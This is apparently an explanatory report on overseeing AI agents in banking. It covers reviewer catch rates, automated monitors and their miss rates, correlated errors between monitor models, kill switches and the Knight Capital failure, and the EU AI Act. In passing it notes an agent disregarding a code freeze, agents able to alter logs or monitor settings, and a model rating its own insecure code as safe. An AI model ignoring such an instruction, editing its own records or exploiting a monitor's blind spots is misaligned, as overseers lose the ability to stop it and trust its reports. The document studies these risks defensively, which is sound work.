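Respondents to MAS's consultation on its guidelines strongly supported an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk, according to The Business Times. In its July response to the Board's draft, the Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, praised the Board's efforts to promote a consistent approach across countries and said that generative and agentic AI could bring significant benefits (GFMA, 2026). One objection to detailed rules is that a single limit won't suit every firm and would make some pay for reviews that prevent very little loss.

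The worked example supports this objection. If a law required people to review every payment, the bank would be £27,000 a day worse off than if they reviewed only the riskiest tenth. The reviewers would also have ten times as many payments to check, so they would probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

But a bank that sets its own limits can also choose whose losses to count. Suppose customers bear 90% of the loss from each wrong payment. The bank's own loss, L, is then £500, and its expected loss on a payment in the riskiest tenth is £7. Reviewing one of these payments costs £5 and, if reviewers catch 60% of errors, saves the bank an average of £4.20, so the bank would review nothing. Yet reviewing that tenth would save the bank and its customers together £37,000 a day after review costs.

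Regulators could prevent this by requiring firms to include customers' losses in L, write down their estimates of p and d, and keep the records those estimates are based on. Firms could still choose their own approval points, and supervisors could check the calculations.

Small firms may need a simpler rule. The Board's draft lets them use only the practices relevant to them, but it doesn't set a minimum. A credit union with one compliance officer may have too few past payments to estimate p. Requiring approval for every payment to a new recipient would probably be safer than relying on a calculation based on guesses.

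## Whether human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes

How well an approval point works depends on how many mistakes its reviewers catch. The bank with the invoice agent assumed that its reviewers would catch 60% of wrong payments. When researchers have planted mistakes in an agent's work, people have often caught a smaller share.

### What happened with older automation

Psychologists studied how people supervise machines long before language models existed. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis covering fields such as aviation and process control. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. One system counted as more automated than another if it did more of the work within a stage, such as analysing information, or also took over a later stage.

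The experiments measured performance in different units, such as the time to find a fault or the share of correct decisions, so the team ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and compared that order with the order of the results. They counted differences in results that weren't statistically significant as ties. Kendall's tau measures how well the two orders match. It is +1 if performance improves with every increase in automation and −1 if it worsens with every increase.

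The average tau was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for performance after the automation had broken down and people had to do the task by hand. People also tended to know less about the state of the system when more of it was automated (−0.29). Because tau uses only ranks, it doesn't show how much worse people became. The harm was most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions. At the imaginary fraud desk, software crosses that line when it recommends which payments to block instead of only scoring them.

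Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that these results carry over to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel tasks outside their expertise. The four show no consistent pattern. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear plant operators worked in a full-scale simulator. More automation made no difference to their routine performance and improved their awareness of what the plant was doing.

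This is a fair warning about routine work, but it offers little evidence about failures. Only one of those five experiments, with air traffic controllers, measured how people coped when they had to take over, and it found no effect. Onnasch and colleagues cite another of the five, with airline pilots, as a case where automation helped in normal conditions and hurt when it failed. There is too little evidence to conclude whether professionals are prone to the problem.

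A reviewer may also get no sign that an agent has made a mistake. Operators usually know when automation has broken down completely, but an agent that pays a forged invoice reports that the job is done.

### Mistakes that look like finished work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of mistake by giving 36 people who knew Python six short tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect, which the check didn't detect. The researchers had told participants beforehand that the check covered only basic functions.

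Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed.

Participants went beyond the automatic check in 65 of the 71 cases, but often in a way that couldn't reveal the defect. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would show this, because the total should be zero, but asking the agent to "check" the code or rerunning the supplied example might not. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but they recognised it in only 30 of those and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

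Success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the 39% isn't a general catch rate. Some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. But four of the six tasks contained a defect, which soon gave participants much more reason to be suspicious than a bank reviewer has when one payment in 500 is wrong.

People also miss errors when an agent looks things up for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent operates a web browser and shows its steps and screenshots to the user. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most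 common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

For the third study, the researchers designed a new interface that listed the task's requirements, marked which ones the agent had met, and set out the agent's assumptions. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 73% of answers correctly with the old interface and 77% with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

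That small gain came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old interface, not from catching more mistakes. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The new interface helped people find errors about 40 seconds faster, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one.

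Neither experiment shows what people do in their own jobs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers who used agents at work, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers put much of their effort into preparation, restricting what the agent could do, agreeing a plan with it and splitting the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent work, and they often took shortcuts when they reviewed the result. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd.

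Not all the developers interviewed took shortcuts. One read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how it worked. The interviews can't show how many errors each approach let through.

### The argument that agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem will get worse as agents do more, because the people overseeing them will get less practice, follow the work less closely and become less able to step in when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, since a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare cases that require human intervention.

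Mitchell and colleagues add that agents may learn from tired users' approvals, since developers often train models on people's reactions. If these users approve whatever comes with a fluent, confident summary, and developers treat those approvals as signs of good work, the next version will produce more such summaries and get even less scrutiny.

The paper responds to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The second is that clearer explanations and better records will solve the problem, but the paper argues that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust an agent too much. The third is that better-trained agents will need less oversight. According to the paper, nobody has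 yet shown this, and regulations require oversight now.

The reply about explanations fits the result for the new Magentic-UI interface, where a clearer display raised people's confidence but didn't help them catch more errors. The reply about adaptation is less convincing, because participants in the Python experiment became better overseers within a single session. Halfway through, they saw how their first three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their tests were more relevant and they understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain some of the gain.

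Other results from the same experiment suggest that vigilance fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller.

The claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at finding mistakes over time remains largely untested. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues reported getting rusty at coding, but participants who often used agents were no worse at finding defects than those who seldom did. That comparison relied on self-reported experience, which is a crude measure. Following the same people for a year or two would be a much better test. Mitchell and colleagues give no figures for how often people approve or interrupt agents in real use. The evidence that people miss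 agents' mistakes is therefore stronger than the evidence that their ability to find them declines.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

A firm that wants better reviews needs to know why its reviewers fail, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the second Magentic-UI study, participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but a sensible series of steps can still lead to a wrong answer. The bank could ask a reviewer to make her own decision about paying a new supplier before she sees the agent's recommendation.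 She may dislike this, since early evidence suggests that people prefer systems that don't make them think harder.

Reviewers who get too many requests can start approving them out of habit. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. If a reviewer checks 200 payments a day and 0.2% are wrong, she'll see about two wrong ones in a five-day week, so approving without looking would be the right choice nearly every time. Sending her only the riskiest payments, or grouping related actions so that she can judge them together, would help more than telling her to concentrate, which is unlikely to work for long.

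**Too little time** makes a thorough check impossible. In the Python experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. A reviewer with 100 requests in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. The developers also had to reread the rest of an agent's code whenever it corrected one part, in case it had changed something else.

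But more time doesn't guarantee a better review. With the old Magentic-UI interface, participants spent about 271 seconds on the wrong answers they caught and 252 seconds on the wrong answers they accepted. With the new interface, they spent slightly longer on the ones they accepted than on the ones they caught.

**Loss of skill** leaves a reviewer unable to recognise a mistake even after a careful look. Beginners in the Python experiment fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The less experienced participants weren't correspondingly less confident. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who had released a feature in a programming language he or she hadn't known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line, and they all "looked legit". At the bank, a new reviewer who has never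 processed an invoice by hand may not know what a suspicious one looks like. Processing some every week without the agent would help her learn and help experienced colleagues stay in practice.

Even a skilled reviewer with plenty of time can miss a mistake when **information comes only through the agent**. In the first Magentic-UI study, the agent's log showed that three items had been added to a food order. The participant believed the log, but only two items were in the basket. The new interface had the same weakness, because it marked a requirement as met if the agent's own record wrongly listed it as met.

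Suppose a thief emails the bank's agent to say that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the agent's summary lists the change as confirmed by the supplier. A reviewer who sees only that summary can't discover the fraud. She needs to see the email itself and phone the supplier on a number the bank already had. One developer trusted a result more when two agents agreed, but asking a second agent is a weaker check because both might rely on the same email.

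### How much of the outcome the reviewer decides

A bank may say that a person makes the final decision, even if that person never changes anything. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure the person's actual contribution. Their measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit. For an outcome with two possibilities, one of which has probability p, the formula is:

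H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The measure compares the uncertainty about the outcome before and after somebody learns everything the automation observed, concluded and chose:

responsibility = H(outcome, given the automation) / H(outcome)

Any remaining uncertainty must come from the person. The result is 0 if the automation fully determines the outcome and 1 if the outcome doesn't depend on the automation.

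Suppose the agent recommends paying half of the doubtful invoices and holding the other half. Before anyone knows its recommendation, each invoice is equally likely to be paid or held, so the entropy of the outcome is 1 bit. Rosa approves every recommendation, so once the recommendation is known, the outcome is certain and the remaining entropy is 0. Her responsibility is therefore 0 / 1 = 0, even though her name is on every decision.

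Imran overrules one in ten recommendations to pay and one in ten recommendations to hold. The outcome is still evenly split overall, but the recommendation now predicts it only 90% of the time. The remaining entropy is:

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47

Imran's responsibility is therefore about 0.47, even though he changes only a tenth of the outcomes. If he changed one in a hundred, it would be about 0.08.

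The measure counts a reviewer's influence, whether good or bad. If Joe ignores the agent and tosses a coin for each invoice, his responsibility is 1, but his decisions are useless. A careful reviewer who checks every invoice and agrees with a very accurate agent would score close to 0. The bank should therefore investigate a low score, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer is careless.

The measure also covers only what causes the outcome. If a payment goes wrong, the bank may still blame Rosa, and a court may hold her or the bank liable. Douer and Meyer warn that people can be blamed for systems they have little power to control. They applied their model to weapons that select targets automatically and found that a person's share was often low even when the person had major functions. They conclude that keeping a human "in the loop" doesn't ensure that the human has much influence on the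 outcome.

In practice, somebody has to estimate the probabilities from records. The model assumes that the probabilities stay the same over time and that the person knows how good the automation is. Neither assumption is likely to hold just after a firm installs a new version of its agent.

### How to test a reviewer

The most direct test is for the bank to slip known bad payments into the queue and have software stop any that reviewers approve, so that no money leaves. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, their catch rate is probably between 45% and 74%, by the same calculation as for the blocked payments that a bank releases at random.

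The planted errors have to be rare, because reviewers who expect a trap will look harder than usual. In the earlier example, reviewers check the riskiest 1,000 payments a day, and about 14 are wrong. Two planted errors a day would raise the share of wrong payments only from 1.4% to 1.6%, and the bank would have its 50 results in 25 working days. The bank should also plant a mix of errors, some easy to catch and some hard. Results in the Python experiment ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the result of a test with only one kind of error could depend heavily on which kind the bank chose.

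Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to do well on the tests instead of the job. As with rewards for reviewers, the bank also has to count wrong refusals.

Override rates, the share of recommendations that a reviewer changes, are easy to collect. They can sometimes show that a review is bad, though not that it is good. If a reviewer stops only one payment in 1,000 when about 14 are wrong, she catches at most about 7% of the errors. To work this out, the bank needs an independent estimate of the error rate, for example from later complaints. A fall in the override rate during a shift may indicate fatigue if the afternoon's payments are similar to the morning's, which the bank can ensure by assigning them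 at random.

Time per decision is also most useful for finding bad reviews. If checking a payment requires reading two documents, a reviewer who approves it in four seconds hasn't read them. A longer time might mean careful reading or just an interruption. It is more revealing to check whether a reviewer spends longer on complicated cases than on simple ones, or whether her times are falling while her approval rate stays the same.

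More elaborate measurements may not add much. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked participants' eye movements and heart rates, and neither reliably showed who would find a defect. Participants who fixed a silent defect did spend more of the task without typing (62%, compared with 43% for the others), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Asking people how confident they were was of little use. Asking how thoroughly they had checked worked better, but only when each answer was compared with the same person's usual answer.

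To find out whether review leaves it better off, the bank has to compare outcomes with and without review, which none of these measures does. It could take 10,000 of the riskier payments under £200, have reviewers check a random half, and let the other half go out unchecked. If 1.4% are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, about 70 wrong payments will go out without review and 28 with it. The 42 extra mistakes would cost at most £8,400. If the counts were 70 and 66, the reviewers would be preventing very little. The comparison should also include delays and wrong refusals.

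Running the same experiment on payments that each lose £5,000 when they go wrong would cost £210,000. The bank can instead keep reviewing all of these payments and have an investigator check each one the reviewers stop. The bank already knows that the agent would have sent every stopped payment, so each one the investigator finds to be wrong is a loss that the review prevented.

If the reviewers turn out to catch only 10% of wrong payments, reviewing the riskiest tenth of payments would still save slightly more than it costs. But the bank would have set its other limits on the assumption that reviewers catch 60%, so it should lower the caps on what the agent can pay out until the reviews improve.

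## Monitoring an agent and stopping it

Reviewers at an approval point see only the actions that need their consent. An agent also opens files, searches databases and runs other programs. A bank with many agents could easily log 100,000 actions a day. If a person needed ten seconds to check each one, the bank would need 35 people reading for eight hours without a break. If ten of the day's actions were bad, each reader would see one about every three or four days.

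An agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that, in its June draft, the Board accepts that people can't watch agents in real time on this scale and suggests that firms may need a second AI system to help watch the steps.

### What an automated monitor does

An automated monitor reads the record of what an agent does, such as the commands it gives, the files it opens and the payments it prepares. It scores each action for how likely it is to be harmful or outside the agent's task. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the monitor either blocks the rest or escalates them to a person, who decides. Some monitors score actions before they happen and can prevent harm, while those that read the record afterwards can only limit the damage.

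The monitor may be a few fixed rules, a language model or both. The Board's draft also suggests looking for patterns across actions, such as an agent searching databases its task doesn't require.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's programming agent. Fixed rules let through actions that can't do much damage, such as reading a file, and a language model judges the rest. The model receives the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might sway it. When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person takes over.

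### Ten bad actions among 100,000

Suppose the bank's monitor catches 95% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. With 10 bad actions among the day's 100,000, it raises:

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms

99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, even though both percentages sound good. If an analyst clears 50 alarms a day, as at the imaginary fraud desk, the bank needs 21 analysts. The analysts will also miss some of the bad actions the monitor flagged. If they recognise 60% of those actions, the bank stops fewer than six of the original ten.

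Cutting false alarms from 1% of harmless actions to 0.1% would reduce the number of analysts from 21 to three. The bank could do this by raising the monitor's threshold, but the monitor would then miss more bad actions. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would catch one more bad action every two or three days, but it would barely help with staffing.

Checking in two stages eases this trade-off. A quick check that flags actions readily covers every action, and a slower, more thorough check covers only the flagged ones. Anthropic published error rates for its monitor with and without the second check. The table applies them to the bank's 100,000 actions.

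| | Harmless actions flagged | Bad actions missed | False alarms a day | Bad actions caught a day | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 8,500 | 9.3 | 171 |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 400 | 8.3 | 9 |

The careful check lets through about one more bad action a day but needs 162 fewer analysts. At £40,000 a year each, those analysts would be worth hiring only if a bad action cost the bank more than about £17,000.

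The bank may need even fewer than nine analysts. If the monitor blocks actions without human review, most false alarms only make the agent retry, and analysts can concentrate on agents that are blocked several times in a row. If false blocks were independent, three in a row would happen about once every five months. Such runs would be more common in practice, because an agent's second attempt often resembles its first.

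Anthropic's 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real bad actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In Anthropic's later study, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the monitor blocked 89% of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for paid testers, who weren't working on their own projects. The company still advises people to check high-stakes changes themselves.

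In an outside stress test summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review*, the monitor did far worse, missing 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's request and wrongly flagging 19.8% of the others. The 128 scenarios varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do, so they were probably harder than ordinary work. Another Claude model did much of the marking. Versions of the same product had miss rates of 11%, 17% and 81%, so a bank can't rely on a supplier's figure. It has to plant bad actions among its own agents' work and count how many the monitor catches.

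### When a second AI repeats the first one's mistakes

A bank that worries about the 5% of bad actions its monitor misses could add a second monitor. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same things. If each misses a share p of bad actions, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If each monitor misses 5% of bad actions (p = 5%) and their misses are unrelated (r = 0), only 0.25% of bad actions get past both. If they always miss the same actions (r = 1), 5% still get past and the second monitor adds nothing. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six companies on 41 research questions. The correlation between their failures was 0.43 or 0.21, depending on how the answers were scored. If monitors' misses were correlated to the same degree, 2.3% or 1.2% of bad actions would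 get past both. The second monitor would then catch between half and three quarters of the actions the first one missed, compared with 95% if their misses were unrelated. It could also nearly double the false alarms if either monitor could raise one.

A check is least independent when an agent reviews its own work in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier work than when the same action appeared in a new conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve insecure code that planted instructions had led it to write. Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. A firm can therefore avoid much of the problem by starting a new conversation for the check. It should also test the monitor on the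 agent's real actions, because the bias was weaker or absent when models judged examples from elsewhere.

A model has the same gaps in its knowledge when it starts a new conversation. *When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of 30 pieces of code and text, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other models, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. A weaker model from another company was no better than the original. The study is a single-author preprint, and some of its records for the same-model reviews are incomplete.

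Buying the monitor from a different supplier doesn't guarantee independence, because suppliers train their models on much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair from different companies chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although no public information connected the two models.

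Recent studies in specialised fields have found similar overlaps in models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on difficult medical cases, and most of the systems picked the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

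Models with a high rate of shared errors may still rarely fail together. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different families on 198 hard science questions and 530 mathematics questions. All four agreed on an answer marked wrong for six science questions and no mathematics questions. Two of those six were marking errors. A second model can therefore be very useful when models seldom make mistakes. It helps least with cases that are hard for all of them, and those may be the bad actions that the first monitor misses.

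Some pairs of models are also more independent than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models wrote by testing how well a compression program could shorten their texts together. The models then took ten unrelated tests. Wrong answers coincided more than chance would predict, but the excess was about half as large for the pairs that wrote most differently as for those that wrote most alike.

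These studies mostly used exam questions, so a bank still has to test its own agent and monitor together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a ratio for pairs of AI systems that write and check software. To adapt it, the bank would divide the monitor's miss rate on the agent's own bad actions by its miss rate on bad actions that somebody else planted. If the monitor misses 15% of the agent's bad actions and 5% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, which suggests that the agent and monitor share blind spots, whereas a ratio of 1 would suggest that they don't. To calculate the ratio, the bank needs another way to find the agent's bad actions, such as customer complaints or an investigator's random checks.

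### What the monitor is allowed to see and change

Two different models can make the same mistake if one passes its misunderstanding to the other. *Who Verifies the Builder* (2026) warns that in software, a second agent that reads the first one's code or reasoning may adopt its interpretation of the task. Suppose a customer asks the bank's agent to pay "the March invoices", meaning those due in March, and the agent pays those dated March. A monitor that receives only the agent's plan will find that every payment matches it, so it needs the customer's own words to catch the mistake.

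The monitor also needs records that the agent can't alter. If the agent writes its own log, a mistake in the log will mislead the monitor, and an agent with permission to edit old entries could erase the evidence. The bank should have the payment system record each payment directly, and neither the agent nor the monitor should be able to change those records. The agent shouldn't be able to change the monitor's settings either.

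For some risks, the most independent check is ordinary software rather than another AI system. A short program that compares the day's total payments with a cap won't share a language model's misreading of an invoice. It can't detect a forged invoice, but it will flag the problem if the agent pays one 400 times and the total exceeds the cap.

### How much harm happens before the agent stops

A monitor's alarm is useful only if somebody or something can stop the agent in time. The likely loss before that happens, or exposure, is:

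exposure = actions per minute × minutes until the agent stops × average loss per action

Suppose a fault makes the invoice agent send every payment to the wrong account. It makes 20 payments a minute, each for £5,000, and the bank can't recover any of the money. The bank loses £3 million if it takes 30 minutes to stop the agent, and £200,000 if it takes two.

The same calculation works for Knight Capital's failure in August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the system made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill just 212 customer orders. That is about 89,000 trades a minute, at an average loss of $115 each:

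89,000 × 45 × $115 ≈ $460 million

Each minute of delay therefore cost about $10 million on average, although the loss may not have built up evenly.

The fault began when a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still contained an old, defective function. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Staff did not act on the emails, which were not designed as alerts.

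When the market opened, senior employees at Knight saw a large position building up in one account. But the firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians searched for the cause while it kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the losses worse.

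Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. Knight's monitoring screen didn't show the limits, raised no automatic alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The SEC notes that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. Even a crude check would have caught the problem, because 212 orders went in and millions came out.

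The bank should therefore let the employee on duty pause the agent before anybody knows what is wrong. Suppose an unnecessary pause costs £2,000 in late payments, and waiting ten minutes for a diagnosis would cost £1 million if the fault were real. Pausing immediately is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 1 in 500. An employee who has to ask a manager first, or who expects to be blamed for a false alarm, will probably wait too long.

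### Ways of stopping an agent

A fixed limit, such as the cap on the agent's payments, works fastest because nobody has to notice a problem first. It has to be in a system the agent can't change.

A pause is the natural response to an ambiguous alarm because it stops new actions but keeps the agent's work in place. Staff can then inspect the work and let the agent continue if the alarm was false. But a pause that relies on the agent obeying an instruction may fail, as Jason Lemkin's code freeze did.

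Withdrawing access is more reliable. If the bank cancels the agent's login, the payment system will reject its requests whatever the agent does. Staff also need to cancel the access of any other agents it has started and find any payments it has scheduled. They should practise this, because a forgotten second login could keep the agent working while everybody believes it has stopped.

After the agent stops, the bank may be able to reverse some of its actions. This reversal, called rollback, requires a copy of the earlier records or a way to cancel each action. Rollback can bring back an old fault, as Knight's technicians discovered, so the bank should test the earlier version before relying on it.

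When a bank stops an agent, somebody has to do the agent's work. The Financial Stability Board describes "kill switches" that range from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover from the agent to people. If the agent pays 10,000 invoices a day and the bank has ten employees who can each pay 100 by hand, they can do only a tenth of the work. The bank should decide beforehand which payments come first, such as those to small suppliers who might otherwise be unable to pay their staff. The ten employees also need regular practice. If the bank has dismissed everyone who knows how to pay an invoice, managers will be reluctant to stop the agent.

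### Article 14 and the safe state

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

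These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. The creditworthiness category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and paying business invoices isn't on the list, so neither of the imaginary bank's agents would have to meet Article 14, however much money they handled.

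Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that stopping an agent is less straightforward than the stop requirement implies. An agent may already have placed orders or sent money that nobody can get back, and there may be no clearly defined safe state to return to. They also object that Article 14 focuses on human attention, when people need automatic logs and alarms to control an agent that works so quickly.

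The objection about safe states is a good one. For example, stopping an agent after it has cancelled a factory's old passwords but before it has issued new ones locks everybody out. The objection about logs is weaker, because Article 12 of the same Act already requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, though a log doesn't raise an alarm by itself.

Designers can often add a safe state to a job that lacks one. The agent could issue each team's new passwords and check that they work before cancelling the old ones. Staff could then stop it at any moment and every employee would still have a working password. Some jobs don't allow this. A furnace may be damaged if its controller stops halfway through a heating cycle, so the factory should have an engineer approve the whole cycle before it begins and keep someone nearby who can finish it by hand.

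## Many institutions using similar agents

A bank can cap its agent's payments, test its monitor and practise switching the agent off, and still lose money because of what other banks' agents do. Its precautions may add to the danger, because a rule that protects one firm can hurt everybody once enough firms follow it.

### How one loss limit triggers the next

Suppose five investment funds each own a large block of the same company's shares, which trade at £100. Each fund has told its agent to sell the whole block if the price falls to a set limit, and each sale pushes the price down by £4. Bad news then lowers the price to £95.

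| Fund | Limit | Price when it sells | Price after its sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £95 | £95 | £91 |
| B | £92 | £91 | £87 |
| C | £88 | £87 | £83 |
| D | £84 | £83 | £79 |
| E | £80 | £79 | £75 |

The news caused £5 of the fall, and the funds caused the other £20 by trying to protect themselves, so that £20 comes from endogenous risk. Every agent did what its owner wanted. A's limit served A well because A sold first and got the best price. If only A had set a limit, the price would have stopped at £91.

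If the news had taken only £4 off the price, nobody would have sold. If B had set its limit at £90, the chain would have ended with A. B can't work this out from its own records, because it doesn't know A's limit. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) makes a similar mathematical argument that trading programs that respond to the same market conditions can each pass an audit and still be fragile as a group.

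The outcome also depends on how fast buyers react. Suppose a pension fund will buy when the price is below £90, and its purchase would raise the price by £4. B's sale takes the price to £87, which is below C's limit. If the fund buys before C's agent acts, the price goes back to £91 and C doesn't sell. If the fund's managers need an hour to agree, the agents will have finished selling by then, and the purchase will only raise the price from £75 to £79.

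### Run or stay

In their 2024 paper on AI and financial crises, Danielsson and Uthemann argue that a firm facing a shock has two basic choices. It can stay, by keeping its assets or buying more while they are cheap. Or it can run, by selling whatever it can, calling in loans and cancelling credit it has promised.

Either choice can be a mistake. Suppose a bank loses £10 million if it runs and no crisis follows, because it sold good assets cheaply, and £90 million if it stays and a crisis does follow. If q is the chance of a crisis, running is cheaper on average when:

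q × 90 > (1 − q) × 10, so q > 0.1

But q depends on what the other banks do. If each bank expects the rest to stay, it might put the chance of a crisis at 5%, so they all stay and there probably isn't one. If each expects the rest to run, it might put the chance at 60%, so they all run and cause a crisis. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, so the same banks with the same assets could end up in either position.

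The size of the shock therefore matters, and so does what each system expects the others to do. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI systems will learn to predict each other by watching each other's trades, and that firms that buy analysis from the same few suppliers will see the same risks. Both make it easier for firms to run at the same time.

Their third factor is the objective of financial firms, which is to make as much profit as they can without going bankrupt. On perhaps 999 days in 1,000 they pursue profit, and on the other they care mostly about survival. An AI system with the same objective would steady the market on ordinary days by buying assets that had become too cheap, but would sell as fast as possible when it calculated that its owner might fail. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to make small fluctuations smaller and extreme ones larger. Stress that used to take days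 or weeks to develop could develop in minutes or hours.

Speed would also leave less time for persuasion. In 1907 the banker J. P. Morgan talked other Wall Street banks into helping contain a panic. An AI system might sell a bank's assets before the bank's chief executive could answer a call from the central bank.

Most of this argument is theory. Past bank runs provide good evidence that people run when they expect others to, but nobody has observed an AI-driven crisis, as Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge. They also didn't calculate the "minutes or hours" from a model. Some of the acceleration happened without AI agents in March 2023, when depositors at Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day.

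### Automated selling before language models

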